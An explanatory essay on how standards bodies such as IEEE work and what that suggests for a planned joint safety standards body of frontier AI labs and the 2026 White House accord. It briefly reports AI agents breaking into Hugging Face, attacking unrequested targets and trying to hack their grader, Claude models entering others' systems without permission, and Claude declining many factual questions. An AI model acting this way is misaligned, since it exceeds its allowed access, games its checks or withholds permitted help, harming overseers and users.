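# What technical standards consortia reveal about rival AI labs agreeing on safety practices

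## How competing firms write a shared standard

A technical standard is a written rule that many organisations follow so that their products or practices match. Standards set the distance between railway rails, the shape of a USB plug and the radio signals that pass between a laptop and a router. ISO and IEC, two international bodies whose standards cover most of industry, define a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that gives rules "for common and repeated use". Roberts and Ziosi adopt this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that industry does most of the writing and that standards are voluntary unless a law refers to them. Many of the people who write a standard work for competing firms.

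Rival AI companies now want to do something similar for safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body. All three are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has its own frontier safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. The older standards bodies may offer clues about whether the new one can work.

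### Formal organisations and consortia

A formal standards organisation covers many technologies, follows published rules of procedure and is recognised by governments or accreditors. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Experts draft the text as individuals, but countries vote on it. Approval requires a two-thirds majority of the countries that take part in the relevant committee, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. In most projects at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering society, engineers vote in their own names. The *Standards Board Bylaws* of IEEE SA, the society's standards arm, require them to act on their own "qualifications and experience" and to disclose who employs them or pays for their attendance. IEEE also runs projects in which companies hold the votes and may instruct their representatives.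 Companies join ETSI, the European telecommunications body, directly.

A consortium is a standards body that a group of firms founds and governs, usually for one technology. Ericsson, IBM, Intel, Nokia and Toshiba set up the Bluetooth Special Interest Group in 1998 to develop a short-range radio link. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes specifications for web pages, fits this definition more loosely because Tim Berners-Lee started it at a university and its members include universities and public bodies. According to the *Proceedings of the 2017 ITU Kaleidoscope* (2017), a small group of founders, or "promotors", typically writes a consortium's procedures, and the governing bodies do not necessarily represent the whole membership. IEEE, by contrast, opens its standards meetings to any interested party and charges ordinary working-group members no membership fee in projects where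 individuals vote.

Consortia rose in the late 1980s as a challenge to the traditional standards organisations, but the Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019) observes that many later became indistinguishable from accredited bodies, which often cite consortium standards in their own. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) found in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that most standards bodies have adopted some version of openness, balance of interests, consensus and a right of appeal. The reasons include antitrust law, trade law, public purchasing rules and custom.

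### Wi-Fi 7, from proposal to product

The history of Wi-Fi 7, the trade name of IEEE 802.11be, shows each stage of writing a standard. In May 2018, the IEEE 802.11 Working Group, the committee that writes the Wi-Fi specifications, formed an interest group to discuss a faster version. A study group followed that July, and a task group was formed in May 2019 to draft the standard (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *IEEE 802.11be Wi-Fi 7*).

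The formal proposal came between those two steps. IEEE requires every drafting project to have a short authorising document that sets out its scope and why it is needed. The Standards Board approved the one for Wi-Fi 7 on 21 March 2019. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *P802.11be PAR extension*, a later request for more time, reproduces the original terms. The new version had to carry at least 30 gigabits a second and still work alongside older Wi-Fi devices. The proposers expected about 200 people to take part and hoped to submit a finished text in February 2023.

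Writing began in July 2020. The group met in person six times a year and by teleconference about eighty times. It released a first partial draft in September 2020 and collected members' comments on draft 1.0 in May 2021. A year later the draft failed its first ballot, winning 64 per cent when it needed 75. The tallies below come from the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *LB266* (2022), *LB280 on P802.11be D5.0 has closed* (2023) and *Ballot Summary* (2024).

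| Ballot | Draft | Closed | For | Against | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group | 2.0 | July 2022 | 228 | 127 | 64% |
| Working group | 3.0 | March 2023 | 302 | 76 | 80% |
| Working group | 4.0 | August 2023 | 364 | 40 | 90% |
| Working group | 5.0 | December 2023 | 397 | 21 | 95% |
| Wider IEEE ballot | 5.0 | February 2024 | 111 | 24 | 82% |

A member who votes against a draft must say what is wrong with it for the vote to count, so the failed ballot also gave the drafters 4,120 comments to work through. By the last working-group ballot, new comments had dropped to 195. It is not unusual for a draft to fail its first ballot in this committee. An earlier version, 802.11n, won only 46 per cent at its first vote in 2006, and members told eWeek that drafts generally need several revisions to pass. The Wi-Fi 8 draft passed its initial ballot in September 2026 by 417 votes to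 128, though voters attached 8,016 comments (IEEE 802.11 Working Group, *WG initial ballot on P802.11bn/D2.0 has closed*, 2026).

After the working group stage, the draft goes to a wider ballot meant to bring in people who did not write it. The Wi-Fi 7 ballot group had 180 members. The process was open, but 82 of them registered as producers of components, systems, software or other goods, compared with 21 as researchers and one as a consumer.

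A review committee then checks the file to see whether the group followed the procedure. It does not judge the technology, as IEEE SA's *Gaining the Final Approval* explains. In September 2024 the committee recommended Wi-Fi 7 on condition that the board also approve the revised base standard it amends, according to IEEE SA (2024), and the board considered both that week. Editing took most of another year, and IEEE published the standard on 22 July 2025, more than six years after authorising it. IEEE SA (2022) gives the usual range as six months to over three years for drafting and six months to over a year for the final ballot, so Wi-Fi 7 was slow, but not extremely so.

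A firm that loses a decision can appeal only on procedure. IEEE hears complaints that a committee broke its own rules, but not appeals against technical decisions. Someone who thinks the committee picked the worse design has to object in comments and ballots, and accept the result of the vote.

The last stage is certification, in which a recognised tester checks that a product meets the specification. IEEE leaves this to a consortium, the Wi-Fi Alliance, which owns the certification logo printed on the box. The Alliance opened its Wi-Fi 7 programme on 8 January 2024, six days after the wider ballot had begun and eighteen months before the standard was published (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2024). Broadcom, Intel, MediaTek and Qualcomm, which sell competing Wi-Fi chips, were among the companies that supplied products for use in the certification tests. Qualcomm's general manager for connectivity said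 at the launch that the company's chips were already running in millions of Wi-Fi 7 phones, computers and access points. The industry had built to a draft, and by the time the board voted, changing the design would have been very expensive.

### Why rivals take part, and why they manipulate

A radio that works with every company's router has a far larger market than one that works only with its maker's. In the same announcement, the Wi-Fi Alliance cited a forecast that 233 million Wi-Fi 7 devices would enter the market in 2024 and 2.1 billion by 2028. No manufacturer could have hoped for sales on that scale with a private design. A shared standard also lowers costs, because a chip company can design one radio for all its customers and a laptop maker can buy from whichever supplier is cheapest that year. Certification has value of its own. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED offers a competitive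 advantage and contributes to improved customer experience* (2024) lists an edge in competitive bids and help with marketing among the top reasons member companies gave for seeking it.

Firms also take part to influence the rule. It will exist whether or not a given firm helps write it, and a firm that doesn't take part gets the version its competitors preferred.

That last motive also gives firms a reason to cheat. Most engineering problems have more than one adequate solution, and a specification usually has to pick one. The choice may hardly matter to users, but it can give a company with a nearly finished product a year's head start over rivals who must redesign theirs. A company that still earns well from the previous generation may prefer that the committee not decide at all. Patents tend to involve the largest sums, and some firms have hidden theirs until after the vote or filled the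 meeting with people who would vote their way.

### Essential patents, FRAND and hold-up

A standard-essential patent is one that anyone who follows the specification must use. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* define a patent claim as essential if, when the board approved the standard, there was no commercially and technically feasible way to comply without infringing it. The committee could have written the standard to avoid the patent before approval, but manufacturers who comply with the approved standard cannot avoid it.

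Hold-up means raising the price after others have committed. Suppose a committee must choose between two designs for part of a radio. Design A is patented, while Design B is free to use and works equally well but costs ten cents more per device to build. Before the committee decides, no manufacturer would pay more than ten cents per device to license A. The committee chooses A. Two years later, the manufacturers have designed their chips and ordered their tooling, and switching to B would cost them another two dollars per device in redesign and lost compatibility. The patent holder can now charge up to $2.10 per device.

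| | Before the vote | After lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of building B, per device | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Cost of switching from A to B, per device | none | $2.00 |
| Highest royalty a manufacturer would pay | $0.10 | $2.10 |
| Royalties on 50 million devices a year | $5 million | $105 million |

The additional $100 million a year comes entirely from the committee's decision, because the invention itself has not improved. A patent holder might gain roughly that much by steering the decision. If the two designs had cost the same to build, the royalty before the vote would have been close to zero, and nearly all of the later price would have come from lock-in.

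The usual remedy is a promise, known as FRAND, that the owner will license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. American lawyers often drop the first word and write RAND. Renaud and Cary's *IEEE Clarifies RAND Commitment for Standard-Essential Patents* explains that IEEE, like many standards bodies, had long asked patent owners to license either free of charge or on such terms, but the meaning of "reasonable" was unclear. Under IEEE's current policy, a reasonable rate excludes any value the patent gained from being in the standard, which in the example would bring the royalty back to about ten cents. An owner who makes the promise also gives up the right to seek a court order stopping the sales of a manufacturer that is willing to negotiate in good faith. The threat of such an order is what would make a demand for $2.10 hard to refuse.

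However, IEEE does not enforce the price. It does not search for patents, rule on whether a patent is essential, or judge whether a royalty is reasonable. The two companies settle that between themselves, or in court or arbitration. If an owner declines to promise anything, IEEE refers the problem to its patent committee. The process works best if the owner speaks up before the vote, while design B is still available.

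### Compatibility standards and safety standards

Wi-Fi 7 is a compatibility standard. It lets products work together, so each firm gains when others follow it. If a company departs from the standard, its routers fail to connect properly and its customers soon notice. Roberts and Ziosi say companies need little incentive to adopt such standards because they can see the benefit of matching one another.

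A safety standard is a minimum rule that protects users or third parties and costs the firm that follows it. For example, a rule might require a filter on every factory chimney. A factory that leaves the filter out makes the same goods for less money. Its customers see no difference, and the people who breathe the smoke may never buy anything from it. Every factory owner might agree that filters are a good idea and still be tempted to skip one. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that such standards typically need pressure from regulation, reputation or customers.

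Do Not Track was a W3C project for a browser signal that would ask websites not to follow a user around. Websites that honoured the signal would give up data that advertisers paid for, and they did not have to adopt it. Nottingham, who has long worked on internet standards, says the project failed partly because the participants could not agree on what "Do Not Track" meant.

The two kinds of standard can overlap, because a compatibility standard can include safety rules. The Wi-Fi Alliance's label certifies security protections as well as the ability to connect, so a manufacturer that wants the label for commercial reasons must also meet a security minimum. This may be harder to arrange for AI. Roberts and Ziosi note that, open-source models aside, AI companies have relatively little technical need for their systems to work together, so there has been little demand for compatibility standards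 that could include safety rules. Customers also exert less pressure than in trades where a few very large buyers can insist on certification, because the buyers of general-purpose models are spread across every sector. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts, who described low adoption of international AI standards, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work.

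Governments can supply the incentive themselves by writing a standard into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company will be legally presumed to comply if it follows the standards now being prepared by CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's formal standards organisations.

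## What the frontier AI labs have agreed since 2023

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. Since 2023 two presidents have asked AI companies for voluntary promises instead, and the companies have made several more among themselves.

### Promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, using both outside experts and their own staff, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. The remaining commitments covered sharing information about risks, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, marking AI-generated sound and images, publishing what each model can and cannot do, and directing research towards social harms and social problems.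 Nine more companies had signed by July 2024, but the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

As part of the promise to share information, each company agreed to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum is organized as a consortium, but it has mostly produced research and guidance rather than rules that a member could be found to have broken.

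At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, made a more exact promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more companies signed later. Each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework stating the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

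In March 2025, all of the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attacks on them and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. Companies are normally reluctant to tell a competitor any of this. The agreement gives them a way to do so, but outsiders cannot easily see how much they share.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access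 to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The two firms thus kept a safety exchange going despite a commercial dispute, but it was a single exercise and neither committed to repeating it.

In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which would have to show compliance in some other way.

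### How well the companies kept them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all sixteen signatories on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

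A company that scored zero here may still have secured its weights well without saying so, and there are sensible reasons to keep security measures private. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is keeping its promise, and the commitments did not require companies to show evidence that they were.

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and by late 2025 twelve of them had published the safety frameworks they promised. Stelling and colleagues graded these twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so a good part of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a rival already did. Most of the frameworks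 set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, although the companies had agreed at Seoul to set thresholds of roughly this kind.

These scores measure the documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its framework. Still, the record up to 2025 is fairly consistent. Companies readily signed commitments and usually produced something in response, but their work was least substantial where a commitment was expensive to keep or hard to check.

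### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a group of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code, during a safety test. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

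The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also argued that other companies should not treat the incident as only OpenAI's problem, since similar but milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

He had seen little value in earlier proposals for a pause. He wrote that researchers could not have made good use of the extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak for them to learn much about how a powerful system might deceive or escape control. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and he believed that even one or two additional years would greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models during that time, but they would have to spend long enough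 on safeguards for outside evaluators to confirm them.

Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with due attention to whether anyone could verify it.

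Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for others. The evaluators would have desks inside the company, which Amodei compared to the way regulators place supervisors in some banks. He did not think the companies could take the second step alone, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible, and President Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks as "hoaxes".

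Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. He reported that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. This is the company's own account, but the evaluators could contradict it if it were false.

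### The stalled order and the plan for SAFA

The idea of a joint standards body is older than Amodei's essay. In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted industry to provide most of its funding so that it could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power. The Chinese finance site JRJ, in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), dates the proposal to 14 July. Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, rather than a new federal agency. The three labs were also discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

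The companies have said very little on the record. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) described the three as still "considering" one.

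Nearly all the more specific details come from anonymous sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were proceeding without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Stan (2026) repeated the story on the technology site TNW, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but warned that TNW had not confirmed it. Li's Chinese summary, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives many of the details.

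By these accounts, the labs first wanted the government involved. The White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. Li attributes this to public opposition from Huang and from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, while Stan writes that the draft did not win enough support within the administration. Both may well be true. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on industry standards before the government did anything further. Congress was making little progress before the November elections, so the labs were left to set the standards themselves.

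SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, set qualifications for outside auditors, and turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into definite practices. The last of these addresses the poor scores of 2025, because a promise to "protect model weights" is hard to grade until someone defines what protection involves.

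The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add further tests, but they had not settled how the two organisations would divide the work. For Wi-Fi, IEEE writes the standard and a separate consortium certifies the products. If SAFA took on testing, the same organisation, founded by three labs, would write the rules and judge whether those labs' models passed.

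Membership was also open. SAFA would write the criteria that decide which models need assessment, which would give its founders some control over who is covered. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or the many developers of open-source models, though a model that became capable enough could come under the rules later. Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, had already accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

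There is almost nothing to report on enforcement. Stan notes that SAFA's powers "have not been set out". The comparison with FINRA is therefore less informative than it seems, because FINRA can fine or expel a firm and nobody has said whether SAFA could do either.

The founders appear to have wanted leaders with standing in both political parties. The people under discussion to lead the group included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. JRJ reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Li adds that the group had not formally contacted some of the people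 on its list.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page agreement at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name matches an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

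Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking into systems or reaching them in unintended ways.
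2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The wording on hacking follows several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models went beyond their environments during tests. The second layer addresses a different weakness, that companies can ignore warnings from their own staff. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team of the kind the accord describes might have pressed those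 concerns harder, but OpenAI might have ignored the team too.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Three of them had been planning to give SAFA much the same task. Under the White House agreement, however, those three would share it with Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had helped to stop the earlier order. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories committed to them whether or not that happens.

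The membership of these agreements also shifts. The table shows which of the larger companies joined each one, with Forum membership and the EU code as of 2025.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul, 2024 | EU code | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
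| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nvidia | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| xAI | no | no | yes | safety chapter only | yes |

Only the three companies now planning SAFA appear in every column. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but declined to sign the EU code, which, unlike the accord, is tied to a law.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no announced mechanism to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told reporters that models this complex are hard for anyone to come in and examine, which is what an auditor would have to do under the third layer.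 Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Amodei said afterwards that ways to deal with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

The four layers do not limit how fast a company may build. Amodei had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier and Huang had called such warnings irresponsible, but both could sign this text without giving up their positions. In his November essay, Amodei described the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor can assess a company's controls without having an employee's access or still being there the following month.

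### The deadlines set in December

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was given the job of following up the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

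The accord set no dates. On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and they agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. Its statement names SpaceX in place of xAI. The table arranges the dates by layer, using the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer of the accord | What each company will do | Deadline |
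|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

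Unlike most of the promises of 2023, several of these are easy to check, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Day. But most of the deadlines are for setting things up, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The pledges also remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding". The commitment on boards is the weakest, since each company only "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

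The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, since companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Those standards are "internal", so as worded each company could write its own, and six auditors could approve six quite different sets of controls. SAFA's planned duties include deciding who is qualified to audit a frontier lab, but on the reported timetable it may not open until early 2027, after the six companies have chosen their auditors.

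## Three views of a safety standards body run by the labs

Most people who argue about SAFA and the accord agree that frontier AI needs safety rules, but they disagree about who should write them and what should happen to a company that breaks them. Some want the industry to build a good standards body because every alternative looks worse. Others expect the leading labs to use such a body against their competitors. Still others think the labs will ignore inconvenient rules unless a government can punish them.

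### A standards body as the best available tool

Herbert Hovenkamp's *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) makes the fullest argument for a private standards body, largely by ruling out the alternatives. Hovenkamp is a leading American scholar of antitrust law, the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition.

One alternative is to rely on existing law. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, believes that the courts and the FTC can already deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp answers that they would act only after the harm was done. If that were enough, he says, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set standards in advance for buildings, electrical goods and medical devices. A court can make a heater manufacturer compensate the people its product burned, but compensation would be of little use after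 an accident on the scale Amodei fears.

A new law could set standards in advance, but Hovenkamp argues that too many interest groups help write legislation and that a legislature cannot respond quickly when circumstances change. Events in the autumn of 2026 offer some support for his view. Congress was still making little progress two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

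He also rejects a plain agreement among the labs to innovate more slowly. He argues that competitors who control the pace of an industry will choose the pace that earns them the most, which will almost certainly mean much less innovation than the public would want. So his argument supports the testing and auditing rules that SAFA would write, but not the speed limits that Amodei has proposed, at least if the companies set those limits privately.

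The United States has about 600 private standards bodies. Experts usually write their rules, and some of the bodies work closely with governments. The National Fire Protection Association, for example, helps local authorities develop building codes. The National Sanitation Foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators specified what manufacturers should build before a product went on sale, and gave states criteria for their own safety rules. When a government adopts such a standard, it adds the legal force that the private body lacks.

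Hovenkamp thinks a standards body can still have influence without that force. Its members can agree not to deploy or use a product that the body has found unsafe. Insurers often join these organisations, and some refuse to cover products that do not meet the standard. An AI lab that lost its insurance might soon lose customers too. But he asks for a "properly constructed" body, and he cites two Supreme Court cases, *Allied Tube* and *Hydrolevel*, in which members used a standards body against a competitor.

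The labs and their supporters also argue that competition gives each lab a reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule, because a lab that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Felstead warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom on safety, and argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

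*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis wanted his proposed organisation to be able to slow the industry if necessary. Stan reports that on 23 September Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. OpenAI has also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI. Because the three labs first sought federal oversight, their supporters can fairly describe SAFA as the part of the plan the companies could carry out without the government.

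Voluntary rules can also win over people who would fight a regulator, and a modest standard that all six companies accept may do more good than a strict one that never passes. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but warned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Huang and Zuckerberg signed the accord after opposing the executive order that would have involved the government more directly.

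### Rules that favour the firms that write them

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, does not object to guardrails for AI. In the blog post where he accused the large American labs of forming a cartel, he said the real disagreement is over who drafts the rules, "who gets to participate" and whom the rules protect, The Straits Times reported.

A safety rule can hurt a small company even if everyone who wrote it meant well. Suppose SAFA required an outside assessment of every frontier model, and each assessment cost $20 million. A lab with annual sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its sales on one, while a competitor with sales of $200 million would spend 10 per cent. The larger lab might then welcome a longer and more expensive assessment than safety requires, because the extra cost would hurt its competitor more.

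Developers of open models have a different worry, which is that the body could adopt rules their models can't meet. They publish a model's weights, so anyone can copy the model and run it. A lab that keeps its models on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw a model after an incident, but an open developer can do neither once copies have spread. A rule that required either would shut open models out. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, so its text might not show whether the committee that wrote it was worried about safety or market share.

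Li reports that some people fear SAFA could become a new barrier to entry and make it hard for open-model developers to help write the standards. The planners expect to leave these developers out of the first round of assessments, which would spare them the cost for now. But the founders could settle the rules before the open-model developers had a vote, and then apply those rules to them as their models improved. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

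The labs' requests to government have deepened the suspicion. In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. An exemption would let the companies make agreements that most other industries cannot make, and they might keep it even if the regulation that would bind them never came.

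The AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away from a profitable company. A slowdown could work as a moat if it held every lab back, because the leaders could keep their lead and spend less to defend it. If only the leading labs slowed down, their rivals could catch up.

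Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". But they do not oppose all cooperation, and they set out a way to structure safety talks until what they consider real leadership arrives in Washington.

Other critics distrust the warnings that led to these proposals. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, objects that chief executives call their own technology an existential threat but talk as if somebody else should prevent the danger. He advises readers to treat this as misdirection. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how society governs them.

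Some of these critics have interests of their own. Cohere competes with all three of SAFA's founders, and the administration wants AI to advance quickly, so it may object to the slowdown as much as to the exemption. But the critics' argument doesn't require bad faith, since executives who sincerely fear AI can still conclude that the safest rule is one their company already follows. Hovenkamp is much more hopeful about standards bodies but has a similar doubt about competitors who set their own pace.

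### Why a voluntary agreement may need a government behind it

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC in September that "No one thinks self-regulation is enough". That was too strong, since Trump said two days after the broadcast that AI firms should police themselves. Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) reports that Gates wants Congress to pass a law and says safeguards and monitoring have to be "a required thing". He also argued that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry. If he is right, a legal requirement would place little burden on careful companies. It would also apply to companies that refuse to sign any voluntary agreement.

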